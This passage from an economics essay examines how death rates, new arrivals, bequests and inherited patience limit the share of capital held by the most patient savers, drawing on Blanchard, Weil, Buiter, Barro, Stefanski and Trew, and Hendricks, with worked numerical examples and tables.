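An exponent of 1.5 is close to estimates for the United States, which *Skewed Wealth Distributions* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2016) puts between 1.48 and 1.55. The two-type example has an exponent of 2, so it produces too few very large fortunes. Raising r − ρ from 1 to 1.33 per cent would lower its exponent to 1.5.

That match would be misleading, because the rich in the model are people who have lived for an implausibly long time. At r − ρ = 1 per cent, people need 230 years to reach ten times their starting wealth, and in 60 years they don't even double it. Real billionaires under 100 must have become rich in some other way, such as through a successful business or risky investments, which Stachurski and Toda list among the other explanations of the Pareto tail.

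Within the patient class, the exponent hardly changes as lives get longer. In the table above, it falls only from 2.02 at a death rate of 4 per cent to about 1.88 when the death rate is close to zero, because r − ρ shrinks almost in proportion to p. The class ends up with all the wealth, but inequality among its members stays about the same, and no single member ends up with it all.

### Two-hundred-year-old savers

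Ages like these also distort the average wealth of patient savers. In the example, a fifth of the population has been earning for more than 80 years, and these people hold about 70 per cent of patient savers' financial wealth. If everyone instead worked for exactly 50 years and then died, and the interest rate were the same, patient savers would hold about 2 years' pay on average, compared with 25. Life expectancy is the same in both cases. The averages differ because some people in the perpetual-youth model live much longer than expected, and because nobody in it reaches an age at which it makes sense to use up their savings.

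Real death rates look roughly constant only between the ages of about 20 and 40. Blanchard gives yearly rates of 1 per cent at 50, 3 per cent at 60, 16 per cent at 80 and 67 per cent at 100. These rates are close to the Gompertz law, under which the risk of death multiplies by the same factor with each year of age. In an example from Milevsky's *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (2011), a 65-year-old has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 100. At a constant death rate of 2 per cent, the chance would be 50 per cent.

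So the figure of 25 years' pay is a poor guide to what patient people own. The example is more useful for showing what happens to savers who can die but don't age. Blanchard also mentions the economist Robert Barro's suggestion that p could be the chance that a family line ends or stops leaving bequests, which makes a constant rate easier to accept.

### Wages that fall with age

Ageing brings death closer and reduces what people can earn, and the fall in earnings gives them a reason to save. Blanchard's model can include this fall while keeping the death rate the same at every age. Each person's wage declines at a constant annual rate α, as a rough substitute for retirement, and y is now average pay.

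Future wages are worth less to the people now alive, because their share of total pay will shrink as younger people arrive. They discount total future pay at r + p + α rather than r + p. With two types, the average financial wealth of people with discount rate ρ becomes

y × (r + α − ρ)/((r + p + α) × (p + ρ − r)).

Setting α to zero gives the earlier formula. The second bracket in the denominator hasn't changed, so the ceiling on r is still ρ + p. But the condition for owning assets is weaker, because people now need a discount rate below r + α rather than below r. An impatient person who expects their wages to fall will save for that time, even at an interest rate at which they would otherwise borrow.

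If wages fall by 3 per cent a year and r stays at 2 per cent, perhaps because the country can lend abroad at that rate, the impatient go from owing 12.5 years' average pay to holding assets worth about 3.6 years' pay. In a closed economy the extra saving pushes r down, which weakens the effect. With the technology used before, r drops to about 0.4 per cent and the impatient still owe about 2 years' pay. The patient class's holdings fall from 200 per cent of the capital stock to 112 per cent. If wages fall by 5 per cent a year, the patient own 92 per cent of the capital, the impatient own the rest, and r is slightly below zero.

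Blanchard concluded that a higher death rate alone reduces capital and raises r, while wages that fall with age increase capital and lower r. Either effect can be larger, and r can be negative. In that case the economy has so much capital that everyone could be better off with less.

Gârleanu and Panageas (2015), in *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold*, extended this analysis to wages that rise and then fall. Death raises r if newcomers consume less than the average person and lowers it if they consume more. If wages decline steeply enough, newcomers can consume more than average because their best-paid years are ahead of them, while their elders are living on less. In the 2010 draft, they used a death rate of 2 per cent and estimates of how American earnings change with age, and found that r was generally lower than in an economy where nobody died. For realistic careers, saving for old age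 seems to lower r by more than shorter lives raise it.

The risk of death cuts short individual fortunes, but with constant wages it does not make the impatient save. They save because they expect to earn less later in life, and their saving keeps the patient class from owning all the capital. Owners who may cease to exist but never age would face the limit from death but not the limit from falling earnings.

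### Keeping different investors in the market

Gârleanu and Panageas mainly wanted to explain share prices, but they faced a version of the problem with Ramsey's families. Their investors all have the same discount rate, but the bolder ones put more of their money into shares. In models where investors never die, the wealth of one type usually grows faster on average, and that type ends up owning the whole market. Prices then behave as if all investors were the same, so the model can no longer be used to show how cautious and bold investors affect each other.

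They solved this by using Blanchard's population. Each year 2 per cent of investors die and an equal number arrive, a rate they chose to match births and immigration in the United States. A fixed proportion of newcomers is bold and the rest are cautious. All newcomers have the same earnings and no financial wealth.

A long run of good years on the stock market can leave cautious investors with almost nothing, but their share of total consumption can't reach zero, because cautious newcomers keep arriving with wages to spend. The same holds for bold investors after a crash. Each type's share moves with the market and never settles at zero or 100%. Investors as a whole demand less compensation for risk when the bold are rich, and more after they have lost money.

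The mechanism applies whatever makes one type's wealth grow faster, including patience. In the two-type example, the impatient have no net financial wealth, but they account for a third of consumption every year because impatient newcomers keep arriving with 25 years' worth of pay that they haven't yet borrowed against.

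## Whether death or new arrivals do the work

In Blanchard's economy, a newcomer replaces each person who dies, so p is both the death rate and the birth rate. The p in the ceiling on the interest rate, r < ρ + p, could therefore be either one. In the two-type example, annuities pass whatever a patient saver leaves to other patient savers, so deaths don't reduce the wealth of patient savers as a group. Giving births and deaths separate rates shows which one produces the ceiling.

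### A bound with births, deaths and growing wages

Let b be the birth rate, the number of newcomers each year relative to the population. The population then grows at b − p a year. Let everyone's wage grow at g a year as technology improves. In Blanchard's case, b = p and g = 0.

Groth (2016), in *Overlapping generations in continuous time*, shows that the share of the population who arrived t years ago is proportional to e^(−bt), where b is the arrival rate, whatever the death rate p. A cohort shrinks at rate p while the whole population grows at b − p, so the cohort's share falls at p + (b − p) = b. If b is 2 per cent a year, about 30 per cent of people arrived more than 60 years ago, both in a constant population where 2 per cent die each year and in one where nobody dies and the population grows by 2 per cent a year.

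With logarithmic utility, a survivor's total wealth grows at r − ρ. Newcomers start with only their human wealth, h, which rises at g from one cohort to the next. Someone who arrived t years ago therefore started with less than today's newcomers, but now has e^((r − ρ − g)t) times as much as they do. Averaging over all ages gives total wealth of h × b/(ρ + b + g − r) per person. This is finite only if

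r < ρ + b + g.

Subtracting h leaves average financial wealth:

h × (r − ρ − g)/(ρ + b + g − r).

The death rate p no longer appears in the bound. It still affects human wealth, which is h = y/(r + p − g) for someone who now earns y a year, but this only changes the scale of everyone's wealth. Blanchard's bound contains p because population is constant in his model, so the birth rate equals the death rate.

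The most patient group owns assets only if the interest rate r is above ρ + g, the sum of its discount rate and wage growth. The upper limit on r is higher than this by the birth rate, b. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, wage growth of 1.5 per cent and a birth rate of 2 per cent, r must lie between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. Faster wage growth raises both limits equally. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people consume more, the upper limit becomes ρ + σ(b + g), which still doesn't depend on the death rate p.

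Buiter (1986) has the same ceiling in *Death, Population Growth, Productivity Growth and Debt Neutrality*, but writes b as the sum of the death rate and population growth. Buiter assumes the ceiling to make the economy stable, whereas in Groth's version it follows from the steady state, as long as wages are positive.

Groth also shows that newcomers slow the growth of total consumption, because they arrive without financial wealth and so consume less than the average person. Groth calls this the generation replacement effect and describes it as young people replacing those who die. But the size of the effect is b × (ρ + p) × total financial wealth, so it remains if nobody dies (p = 0) and disappears if nobody arrives (b = 0).

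For example, suppose everyone discounts at 1 per cent, b and p are both 2 per cent, and wages are constant. With the technology used before, r settles at about 1.37 per cent, so each survivor's consumption grows by 0.37 per cent a year. Newcomers lower the average by the same amount, so average consumption stays constant.

### Deaths without births

Suppose people die at 2 per cent a year and hold annuities, but nobody new arrives. Half of them discount the future at 1 per cent and half at 4 per cent.

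While they live, patient people's consumption grows 3 percentage points a year faster than impatient people's. People in both groups die at the same rate, so the ratio of the patient group's total consumption to the impatient group's also grows 3 per cent a year. That ratio rises by a factor of 20 over 100 years and about 8,000 over 300 years, exactly as it would if nobody died. If each group started with a million people, each would have about 2,500 left after the 300 years.

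A tontine, an old form of group investment, works in a similar way. A hundred people each put £100,000 into a common fund, and the survivors share the income. When 99 of them have died, the last one receives the income from the whole £10 million. The deaths have left all the income to one person without taking any money out of the fund.

In the economy without births, patient survivors eventually own all the capital and have a claim on everything the impatient survivors earn. The interest rate falls to the patient group's discount rate of 1 per cent, as it would without death. When the birth rate b is zero, the upper and lower limits on the interest rate r are equal.

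### New families that never die

Weil (1989), in *Overlapping Families of Infinitely-Lived Agents*, modeled an economy in which nobody dies, but new family lines keep arriving and inherit nothing from existing families. Weil found that this economy still has most of the properties of a standard overlapping-generations model.

The table below separates the death rate from the rate of new arrivals for the same two groups. As before, wages are constant, people can borrow against future pay, and the technology is the same. Wealth and debt are averages per person, in years of pay.

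| Birth rate | Death rate | Interest rate | Patient: wealth | Impatient: debt | Debt as share of impatient people's human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2.1% | 20 | 8 | 49% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 2% | 0% | 1.9% | 41 | 28 | 52% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 33 | 20 | 71% |
| Approaching 0 | 2% | 1.0% | 48 | 33 | 100% |

Abolishing death more than doubles impatient people's debt. But it also more than doubles the present value of their future wages, so they owe about the same fraction of those wages as before. Reducing births raises that fraction much more, and when births almost stop, impatient people owe everything they will ever earn.

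Like standard overlapping-generations models, Weil's economy can have too much capital, which happens when r is below the economy's growth rate. In the table's row without deaths, r is 1.86 per cent and the population grows by 2 per cent a year. In such an economy, people may pay for an asset that never yields income, because each year more newcomers arrive with wages to spend on it. If the asset's total value grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be a better investment than capital.

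Economists call an asset's price a bubble if it is higher than the present value of the income the asset will pay. In *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2026) derive bubbles in company shares from a model in which people live for two periods, but they note that finite lifetimes "are not essential". They obtain a similar result with people who live forever, as long as new cohorts keep arriving.

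### Who will repay the public debt

Buiter reached the same conclusion about births and deaths when studying government debt. Suppose a government cuts taxes today, borrows to cover the gap and raises taxes later to repay the debt. If people expect to pay all of those later taxes themselves, they save the tax cut and nothing else in the economy changes. Economists call such debt neutral. Buiter proved that debt is neutral only if the death rate and population growth add up to zero, which means that the birth rate, b, is zero.

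A government could cut taxes by £1,000 per person, let the resulting debt grow at the interest rate, and repay it after 30 years with an equal tax on everyone alive.

If the birth and death rates are both 2 per cent, each taxpayer will owe £1,000 plus interest. People alive today have a 55 per cent chance of living to pay it, so the future tax costs them £549 in present value, and the tax cut leaves them £451 better off.

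In Weil's economy, with a birth rate of 2 per cent and no deaths, everyone alive today will still be alive when the future tax is due. But the population will have grown by 82 per cent, so each person's share of the tax will be 55 per cent of what it would be without that growth. The future tax again costs £549, and people are again £451 better off.

If 2 per cent of people die each year and nobody is born, only 55 per cent will be left to pay the tax, and each will owe £1,822 plus interest. Anyone who puts the £1,000 into an annuity today will have exactly enough to pay the tax if they survive, so nobody gains or has a reason to spend more.

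The two results match because both depend on who owns future wages. If nobody new arrives, the people alive today own all future wages and will pay all future taxes. Patient lenders can then gradually acquire claims on everything that anyone will earn. Newcomers bring wages that nobody alive today owns or can pledge. Buiter emphasises that living forever doesn't link a person to these newcomers. That would take gifts or bequests between generations.

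Neutrality still holds when productivity grows, because growth raises the future income of people alive today and the government's tax base at the same rate. Likewise, wage growth moves both limits on r by the same amount.

Death still affects how people respond to the tax cut. People with a discount rate of 1 per cent and a death rate of 2 per cent spend 3 per cent of the £451 in the first year, or about £13.50. If they never die, they spend only £4.50. Buiter points out more generally that changes in the death rate and in population growth affect the economy differently, although only the sum of the two rates matters for neutrality.

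### Undying savers who differ in patience

Everyone in Buiter's model is equally patient, so it can't show how differences in patience affect who ends up with the capital. In Bouché and Pakhnin's model, people discount the future at different rates. No one dies, but new people keep arriving with no wealth, and those already there don't consider the newcomers' interests.

They assume that firms can readily substitute capital for labour and that σ is the same at every level of consumption. They then prove that the economy has exactly one steady state in per-head terms, in which either only the most patient people own capital or some less patient people do too.

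The logarithmic example with no loans against future wages shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose nobody dies, births are 2 per cent a year, wages are constant, and half the population discounts at 1 per cent. If that half owns all the capital, r settles at about 1.3 per cent. What happens next depends on the other half:

- If they discount at 4 per cent, an interest rate of 1.3 per cent gives them no reason to save. They spend their wages, and the patient half own everything.
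- If they discount at 1.2 per cent, they save as well. The interest rate falls to about 1.25 per cent, and they end up with about 16 per cent of the capital.

More births allow more people to own capital. If births rise to 4 per cent, the patient half own all the capital only if the others discount at more than about 1.7 per cent. But discount rates may easily differ by more than that, so with new arrivals but no deaths, most people could still have only their wages.

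Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from a steady state in which only the most patient own capital to one in which others do too. In the logarithmic example, each policy works by raising the return that savers receive. Suppose the less patient half discount at 1.35 per cent, slightly too much for them to save at first:

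- Public debt competes with capital for people's savings. Debt of about 1.1 years' pay per person raises r to 1.35 per cent, and any further debt gives the less patient half a reason to save.
- A tax on wages leaves patient newcomers with less to save, so capital becomes scarcer. A tax of about 13 per cent, spent on public services, also raises r to 1.35 per cent.
- A capital subsidy increases the return directly. If the government pays for it with a wage tax, about two thirds of a percentage point is enough.

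Ownership spreads in all three cases, but average income doesn't always rise. In this example, the debt and the wage tax slightly reduce the capital stock, which lowers output. The subsidy increases both. The wage tax also lowers everyone's take-home pay, including that of the people who start to own capital because of it.

### When nobody holds an annuity

Few people buy annuities, so the results above oversimplify what happens to wealth at death. Without annuities, savers earn only r, so their consumption grows at r − ρ − p and they save less. When they die, they leave money they had meant to spend. De Nardi and colleagues estimate that such unplanned bequests make up more than half of what American retirees leave.

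Who receives this money matters more than the death itself. Suppose the two groups have discount rates of 1 and 4 per cent, the population is constant, 2 per cent of people die each year, and no one can borrow against future wages.

First, suppose each person has one heir, who is equally patient and starts earning when the parent dies. The heir inherits the parent's wealth and expects the same future wages. The family line's total wealth therefore keeps growing at r − ρ − p, as it would for a person who never died and had a discount rate of ρ + p. That rate is 3 per cent for patient families and 6 per cent for impatient ones, so the patient families end up with all the capital, even though none of the parents wanted to leave anything. The risk of death makes every family save less, and r settles at 3 per cent rather than 1 per cent, but the two discount rates differ by as much as before.

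If the state takes the estates instead and spends the money on public services, each newcomer starts with only a wage. The interest rate settles at about 3.5 per cent, and patient people each hold wealth worth about 10 years' pay, compared with 13 if they had annuities. Death now takes wealth from the patient class, but the impatient still have no reason to save, so the patient own all the private capital.

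The state could also divide the estates equally among newcomers, giving each about 5.4 years' pay on top of their wages. Impatient people spend this gift within about 20 years, and those who are still spending it own about 6 per cent of the capital at any time. The patient own the other 94 per cent.

Heirs may also differ from their parents in patience. In the model in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), some people die each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is unrelated to their own. A patient saver's fortune can then pass to someone who spends it. This prevents the most patient people from owning everything, even though the wealth stays in the family.

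### What newcomers must bring

Newcomers limit the patient class's wealth only if they have income of their own. In the two-type example with annuities and loans, where birth and death rates are 2 per cent and the labour share is two thirds, impatient people account for a third of consumption. If the labour share falls to one third, their share of consumption falls to about 24 per cent and r rises from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. As the labour share approaches zero, newcomers have almost nothing to spend or save, so impatient people's share of consumption approaches zero and r approaches, but does not exceed, its ceiling of 3 per cent.

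New arrivals must also have income separate from existing fortunes. In standard growth models with households that live forever, as Groth explains in *The Basic Representative Agent Model* (2015), births enlarge existing families and add no one with independent interests. Such a population can grow by 2 per cent a year while b, as defined in the bound, is zero. If all families grow at the same rate, the most patient ones still end up with all the capital.

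The birth rate b in the bound therefore counts only newcomers who don't join an existing fortune, unlike the birth rate in population statistics. An immigrant who arrives with no assets and keeps their own wages counts in full. A child who will take over a patient parent's fortune doesn't count, and neither would a copy of an AI agent if the copy's earnings belonged to the original's owner. If births were 2 per cent a year but half the newcomers joined existing family fortunes, b would be 1 per cent, and the gap between the lower and upper limits on r would be half as wide.

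## Heirs who share the founder's patience and heirs who do not

Heirs to a fortune don't count as newcomers, so a family could use bequests to escape the limit that newcomers place on patient savers, as long as each heir keeps saving as the founder did. That depends on what parents want for their children and how patient the children turn out to be.

### A chain of parents that plans like one person

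Barro (1974), in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, argued that a chain of mortal parents and children can behave like one person who never dies. Barro wanted to know whether people save a tax cut to cover taxes that their descendants will owe, but the reasoning applies to any fortune. It rests on these premises:

- Parents care about their children's welfare as the children themselves experience it, and not about the act of giving.
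- Every generation leaves a positive bequest.
- Heirs have the same preferences as the founder.
- Each family is a single line, with one parent per child and no in-laws.

Groth (2016), in *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, writes out the steps. A parent's welfare is the well-being from their own lifetime consumption, V, plus the child's welfare multiplied by a weight, D, which is less than 1. The child's welfare includes D times the grandchild's in the same way. Substituting each generation's welfare into the one before gives

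parent's welfare = V₀ + D × V₁ + D² × V₂ + …,

where the subscripts count generations. The parent cares directly only about the child, but plans as if they cared about every later descendant too, each somewhat less than the one before.

The parent can act on this plan only if bequests are positive. A parent who is already leaving money can shift a pound to or from the child by leaving slightly more or less, so consumption follows the Keynes–Ramsey rule from one life to the next.

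A family line's discount rate depends on how patient the founder is and how much they care about their heirs, so a very patient founder who cares only moderately about their heirs starts a fairly impatient line. Suppose generations are 30 years apart and the founder discounts at 1 per cent a year. If the founder values a child's welfare as much as their own, the line also discounts at 1 per cent. If the child's welfare counts for 80 per cent as much, the line discounts at about 1.7 per cent, and if it counts for half as much, at about 3.3 per cent.

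When the premises hold, finite lives limit patient families much less. In the Diamond example, where half of each generation discounts at 1 per cent and half at 4 per cent, the patient half owns 65 per cent of the capital. If patient parents instead value their children's welfare as much as their own and leave bequests accordingly, the interest rate, r, falls from 3.1 to 1 per cent a year and the patient half owns about 92 per cent. Impatient people hold the other 8 per cent as retirement savings.

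### Parents who leave nothing

Parents can't leave their debts to their children. Some would like to, because they expect their children to be comfortable anyway or because they care more about themselves. These parents leave nothing, so their children start with only a wage, as in Diamond's model.

Groth shows that parents leave bequests in the steady state only if they discount their children's welfare at less than the interest rate that would prevail if nobody left anything. In the Diamond example with everyone discounting at 1 per cent, that interest rate was about 2.6 per cent a year, so parents would leave something only if they valued a child's welfare at least 62 per cent as much as their own. Weil's *Love Thy Children* proves that the bequest motive is always too weak to make parents leave anything in economies that would have too much capital without it.

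If families differ, saving by the most patient and devoted ones lowers r, which makes it harder for the rest to meet this condition. Once r falls below another family's discount rate, that family stops leaving bequests. This is why the impatient half in the example leave nothing, even if they love their children as much as the patient half do.

Parents may have other reasons to leave money. Groth lists the pleasure of giving, the prestige of being rich and the wish to influence one's children. Other parents die before they have spent their savings. In all these cases the fortune passes to the heirs, but the parent hasn't planned for the grandchildren, and the next bequest depends on what the heirs want.

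Estimates of how much wealth comes from inheritance differ widely. Groth cites one that gifts and bequests account for 70 to 80 per cent of private financial wealth in the United States, and another, by Modigliani, that puts the share at roughly 20 to 30 per cent. In 1998, only about 30 per cent of American households headed by someone over 55 reported ever having received a gift or bequest. Most families therefore don't seem to pass wealth down through every generation, though the richest may.

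### Lines that end and lines that marry

A chain of heirs can also break by chance. Heijdra and Romp (2008) recall in *A life-cycle overlapping-generations model of the small open economy* that Blanchard's constant death rate, p, can represent this risk.

If one family line in four breaks at each handover, and handovers are 30 years apart, p is just under 1 per cent a year. In the perpetual-youth example with two types, patient savers held an average of 42 years' pay at a rate of 1 per cent and 25 years' pay at 2 per cent. But that example assumed annuities, and no insurer pays a family extra income in exchange for the right to its fortune if the line dies out.

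How a line of inheritance ends also matters. A disinherited child starts with a wage and no wealth, so counts as a newcomer in the bound on r. If the last member of a family dies childless, no newcomer arrives, and the fortune goes to whoever inherits under the will or the law.

Barro's fourth premise fails whenever people marry. Bernheim and Bagwell (1986), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, accept the rest of his argument and show that marriage then leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose a wife's parents give a couple £50,000 and the husband's parents give them £30,000. The government then takes £10,000 from her parents and gives it to his. If all four parents care only about the outcome, her parents cut their gift to £40,000 and his raise theirs to £40,000, so everyone consumes exactly what they did before.

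A person's parents may have other children, whose spouses have parents too, and these family links soon connect almost the whole population. If every link involved gifts made only out of concern for the recipient, no small redistribution between any two people would have any effect. Taxes on earnings wouldn't discourage work, because the money would come back to the taxpayer through changes in other people's gifts, and even market prices wouldn't matter. Since none of this is true, Bernheim and Bagwell conclude that the world "is not even approximately dynastic". Either many parents and children are not linked by gifts, or people care about giving for its own sake.

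Their example also suggests how a patient family can lose wealth through marriage. If the wife's parents are unusually patient and raise their gift from £50,000 to £70,000, the husband's parents have less reason to give £30,000 and can spend some of it themselves. Part of the patient family's savings then pays for the in-laws' consumption. An heir five generations later normally has 32 ancestors from the founder's generation, including the founder.

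Relatives can also disagree about what to do with the money. Groth mentions the Pritzkers, owners of the Hyatt hotel chain, who fought a long series of lawsuits against one another in the early 2000s. Dividing an estate among several children leaves each with less, though the family as a whole still owns it.

### When patience is a fresh draw

In the model of Andolfatto and Redekop, two of Barro's premises fail: heirs' patience is random, and parents don't plan for their heirs.

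People in this model keep the same discount rate for life. At a constant interest rate r, they build up wealth if their discount rate plus the death rate is below r, and otherwise run it down. Among those who live long enough, patient people stop working and live on investment income while their wealth keeps growing, and impatient people end up with only their wages.

Anyone who has built a large fortune must be patient, but their heirs are no more likely to be patient than anyone else. Heirs are therefore less patient on average than the people who made the money, even if nothing went wrong in their upbringing. Andolfatto and Redekop prove that if the population includes both savers and spenders, then for given wages and r, the distribution of wealth eventually takes the same shape, whatever it was at the start.

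They cap each person's wealth for technical reasons, but attribute the result to finite lives. They also believe they could match any observed distribution of wealth by choosing a suitable distribution of patience, so a good match would be weak evidence for the model.

Real heirs probably fall between Barro's, who are exactly as patient as their parents, and these, whose patience is random. Suppose one person in a hundred discounts at 1 per cent and everyone else at 4 per cent. The death rate is 2 per cent, everyone earns the same wage, and each person has one heir, who starts work when the parent dies. Nobody buys annuities, borrows against future wages or saves for the heir's sake. The technology is the same as in the perpetual-youth examples.

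The heir has the same discount rate as the parent with a certain probability. Otherwise, the heir's rate is drawn at random from the population. The table shows the steady state for different values of this probability.

| Chance that the heir copies the parent | Average time a family stays patient | Interest rate | Capital owned by the patient 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 years | 4.8% | 41% |
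| 50% | 100 years | 3.9% | 69% |
| 90% | 500 years | 3.2% | 94% |
| 100% | No end | 3.0% | 100% |

In the top row, impatient people own 59 per cent of the capital but saved none of it. They inherited it from someone patient, either directly or through other impatient heirs. They also spend it slowly. At an interest rate of 4.8 per cent, a succession of impatient heirs would take about 160 years to use up a fortune worth 100 years' pay.

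The shares in the table probably overstate what patient people would own, because a constant death rate lets a few of them live and save for centuries. The shares also depend on how rare patience is, since random inheritance limits a small patient class much more than a large one. If half the population were patient, that half would own about 90 per cent of the capital even if heirs' patience were unrelated to their parents', because half of all fortunes would pass to patient heirs by chance.

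A founder can also try to bind impatient heirs through a trust, which would prevent them from spending the capital.

### How closely children follow their parents

Several studies find that patient parents tend to have patient children. *The Impact of Growth on the Transmission of Patience* (Delli Gatti, Grazzini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Brenøe and Epper (2022) studied Danish families and found that parents pass on a substantial part of their patience, largely through how they raise their children. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2023) cites similar findings from Bangladesh. Genes, imitation and teaching could all play a part, but Stefanski and Trew say the evidence doesn't clearly separate them.

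These findings count against a completely random draw, but they don't show which row of the table is closest to the truth. Stefanski and Trew found no straightforward way to measure how imperfectly children inherit patience. A survey correlation might not settle this either, because what matters here is whether the heirs to large fortunes keep saving.

How strongly children inherit patience may also change with the economy. In the model of Delli Gatti and colleagues, parents try to teach whichever degree of patience they expect to serve their children better. Faster growth makes patience more rewarding, so parents put more effort into teaching it. Delli Gatti and colleagues test this with Americans' answers to the World Values Survey and find that parents put less effort into teaching patience in areas that the Great Recession hit harder. A rich family might therefore raise patient heirs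 in one century and impatient ones in the next.

### Patient families with more children

Even if heirs are less patient than the founder, society as a whole can become more patient. Stefanski and Trew argue that this has been happening for at least seven centuries because patient people have more children. Patient people want more children because having them is partly a form of saving, in which parents pay for them now and care about their welfare later.

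In the model, children inherit their parents' patience exactly, and each family grows in proportion to its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next 25-year period relative to this one. A family with a factor of 0.4, or a discount rate of about 3.7 per cent a year, grows twice as fast per generation as a family with a factor of 0.2, or about 6.4 per cent a year. After ten generations, the first family has grown about 1,000 times as much as the second.

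The most patient family's total consumption grows at the same relative pace as its numbers, so its members don't become richer compared with members of other families. That family still ends up with everything, as Ramsey's conjecture implies, but here because almost everyone belongs to it.

Stefanski and Trew fitted the model to world population, which rose from 0.37 billion in 1300 to 6.08 billion in 2000. They divided people into 10,000 family lines with different discount factors. They took the present spread of patience from experiments in Denmark and a global survey, then used the model to estimate earlier patience. It implies that the average discount rate fell from about 13 per cent a year in 1300 to about 6 per cent in 2000. The most patient families discount at about 2.2 per cent, but the average would still be about 3 per cent in the year 6100.

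They compared the model with historical interest rates, which it was not designed to match:

- In the data, the global real interest rate fell by nearly 11 percentage points on average between the fourteenth century and 2000. The basic model produces a fall of 9 points.
- If everyone is equally patient, the basic model produces a fall of less than 2 points.
- A version with economic growth and accumulating capital produces a fall of just over 6 points. Without differences in patience, r would have risen by more than 2 points.
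- If longer lives also make people plan further ahead, the fall is 8 points. Without differences in patience it is only 0.6.

They estimated that selection for patience explains 59 to 69 per cent of the average decline. They also considered changes in risk and in attitudes to risk, and concluded that these could not account for the pattern.

The link between patience and family size is probably the weakest part of the argument. Stefanski and Trew cite studies that found it among fathers in Bangladesh and women in Indian villages. In a large German survey, they found that people who rated their own patience higher on a scale from 0 to 10 had more children, even after allowing for age and income. English wills from 1585 to 1638 also show that richer people left more surviving children, as the model predicts. But a modern correlation falls far short of showing that patience doubled or halved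 family size in medieval Europe, let alone the world.

The argument also depends on how children inherit patience. Stefanski and Trew added small random differences in patience between parents and children, making children more patient as often as less patient. This sped up the process, because the families that happened to become more patient multiplied. They think only a very strong pull back towards the average could offset this.

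A moderate pull towards a fixed norm may be enough to stop average patience from rising indefinitely, if it acts on every family. Suppose children are, on average, halfway between their parents' patience and the norm, and the spread of patience in the population stays the same. Average patience then rises by only about as much as one generation of selection would add before it levels off. If children stay nine tenths of the way towards their parents, the total rise equals about nine generations of selection, or 225 years. If half of all children copied their parents exactly and the rest were random draws, patient families could still outgrow the others, because the exact copies would keep multiplying. With only random draws, as in Andolfatto and Redekop's model, society would not become more patient, however many children patient parents had.

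## How strong the limit is in models and wealth records

In the worked examples so far, the most patient savers end up with anything from less than half of the capital to all of it. But those examples assume the discount rates. Economists have tried to improve on these assumptions by fitting models to survey data on wealth, and a team in Denmark measured people's patience directly. Rich lists and tax data show how fast deaths and newcomers break up large fortunes, although they don't record how patient the owners are.

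### A small gap in patience

The best-known model is Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's, from 1998. Its families live forever, but each family's patience changes at random about every 50 years, as if a new generation had taken over. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one household owns everything. The model's Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.25 when all families are equally patient, and rises to 0.82 when the most patient families give the next period 0.6 per cent more weight than the least patient do.

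Hendricks (2005), in *How Important Is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?*, put the same gap into a model in which people start work at 22, retire at 64 and face realistic death rates, with no one living past 90. The gap raised the Gini coefficient by less than 0.01 and hardly changed the share of the richest 1 per cent.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Krusell and Smith's periods are quarters. Their gap comes to about 2.4 per cent a year, while Hendricks applied 0.6 per cent to a whole year. But Hendricks also tried a gap of about 6 per cent a year, and the Gini coefficient still rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 unless parents deliberately saved for their children.

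The two models differ because Krusell and Smith's families have few reasons to save. They never retire, and a spell of unemployment lasts two quarters on average. Their typical discount rate is close to the interest rate, r, so a little extra patience puts a family's rate below r, and the family keeps accumulating wealth. Hendricks's households also save for retirement and in case their pay falls permanently. Their discount rates must be well above r, or they would own more than real households do. Even the more patient ones have rates above r, so they stop saving once they have enough.

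To check this explanation, Hendricks removed retirement and most of the earnings risk from the version in which parents care about their children. The small gap in patience then raised the Gini coefficient from 0.38 to 0.61. As in the perpetual-youth model with falling wages, much of the limit on patient people's wealth comes from impatient people's need to save.

### Inferring patience from inequality at different ages

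Hendricks next estimated how much patience varies. In US survey data, wealth inequality falls as a cohort ages, from a Gini coefficient of 0.87 at 25 to 0.65 at 60. A model in which everyone is equally patient produces too much inequality among the young and too little among the old. Differences in patience raise inequality mostly among the old, because patient people build up more savings for retirement. Hendricks therefore looked for the spread of discount rates that best reproduced how inequality changes with age.

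The spread of discount rates is very wide. In the version without bequests, a quarter of households discount the future at about 11 per cent a year, while about one in nine has a rate of roughly −2 per cent, meaning they care more about next year than about this one. If people never died, households that patient would eventually hold all the wealth.

The table shows how much the estimated differences in patience add to the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, depending on what happens to wealth at death and how often heirs copy their parents' patience. In the survey, the richest 1 per cent own about 24 per cent of wealth.

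| What happens to wealth at death | Top 1% share if all are equally patient | Added if heirs' patience is random | Added if half of heirs copy their parents | Added if nine in ten copy them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government takes it | 10.3% | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Heirs get whatever is left | 9.5% | 4 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Parents value a child's welfare as their own | 9.4% | 8 points | 13 points | 29 points |

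In the first two rows, patience adds only about 4 points, despite the enormous differences between people. It adds much more only if parents save for their heirs and the heirs are patient too. In the bottom-right cell, families typically keep the same degree of patience for several hundred years, the closest this model comes to a saver who lives for centuries.

That cell is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In American data, a parent who is 10 per cent richer tends to have a child who is 4 to 5 per cent richer. In the version with devoted parents, the child is about 6 per cent richer if nine in ten heirs copy their parents' patience, and about 4 per cent richer if heirs' patience is random. Bequests in this version also exceed 4 per cent of national output a year, compared with estimates of 1 to 2.65 per cent for actual bequests.

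Even the 13-point figure depends on how the discount rates are chosen. When Hendricks chose them to match the overall distribution of wealth, rather than the pattern by age, devoted parents no longer made much difference and patience again added about 4 points. For ordinary households, 4 points is probably the safer figure. The survey includes too few rich people to show much about the largest fortunes.

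### Matching the data with modest differences or none

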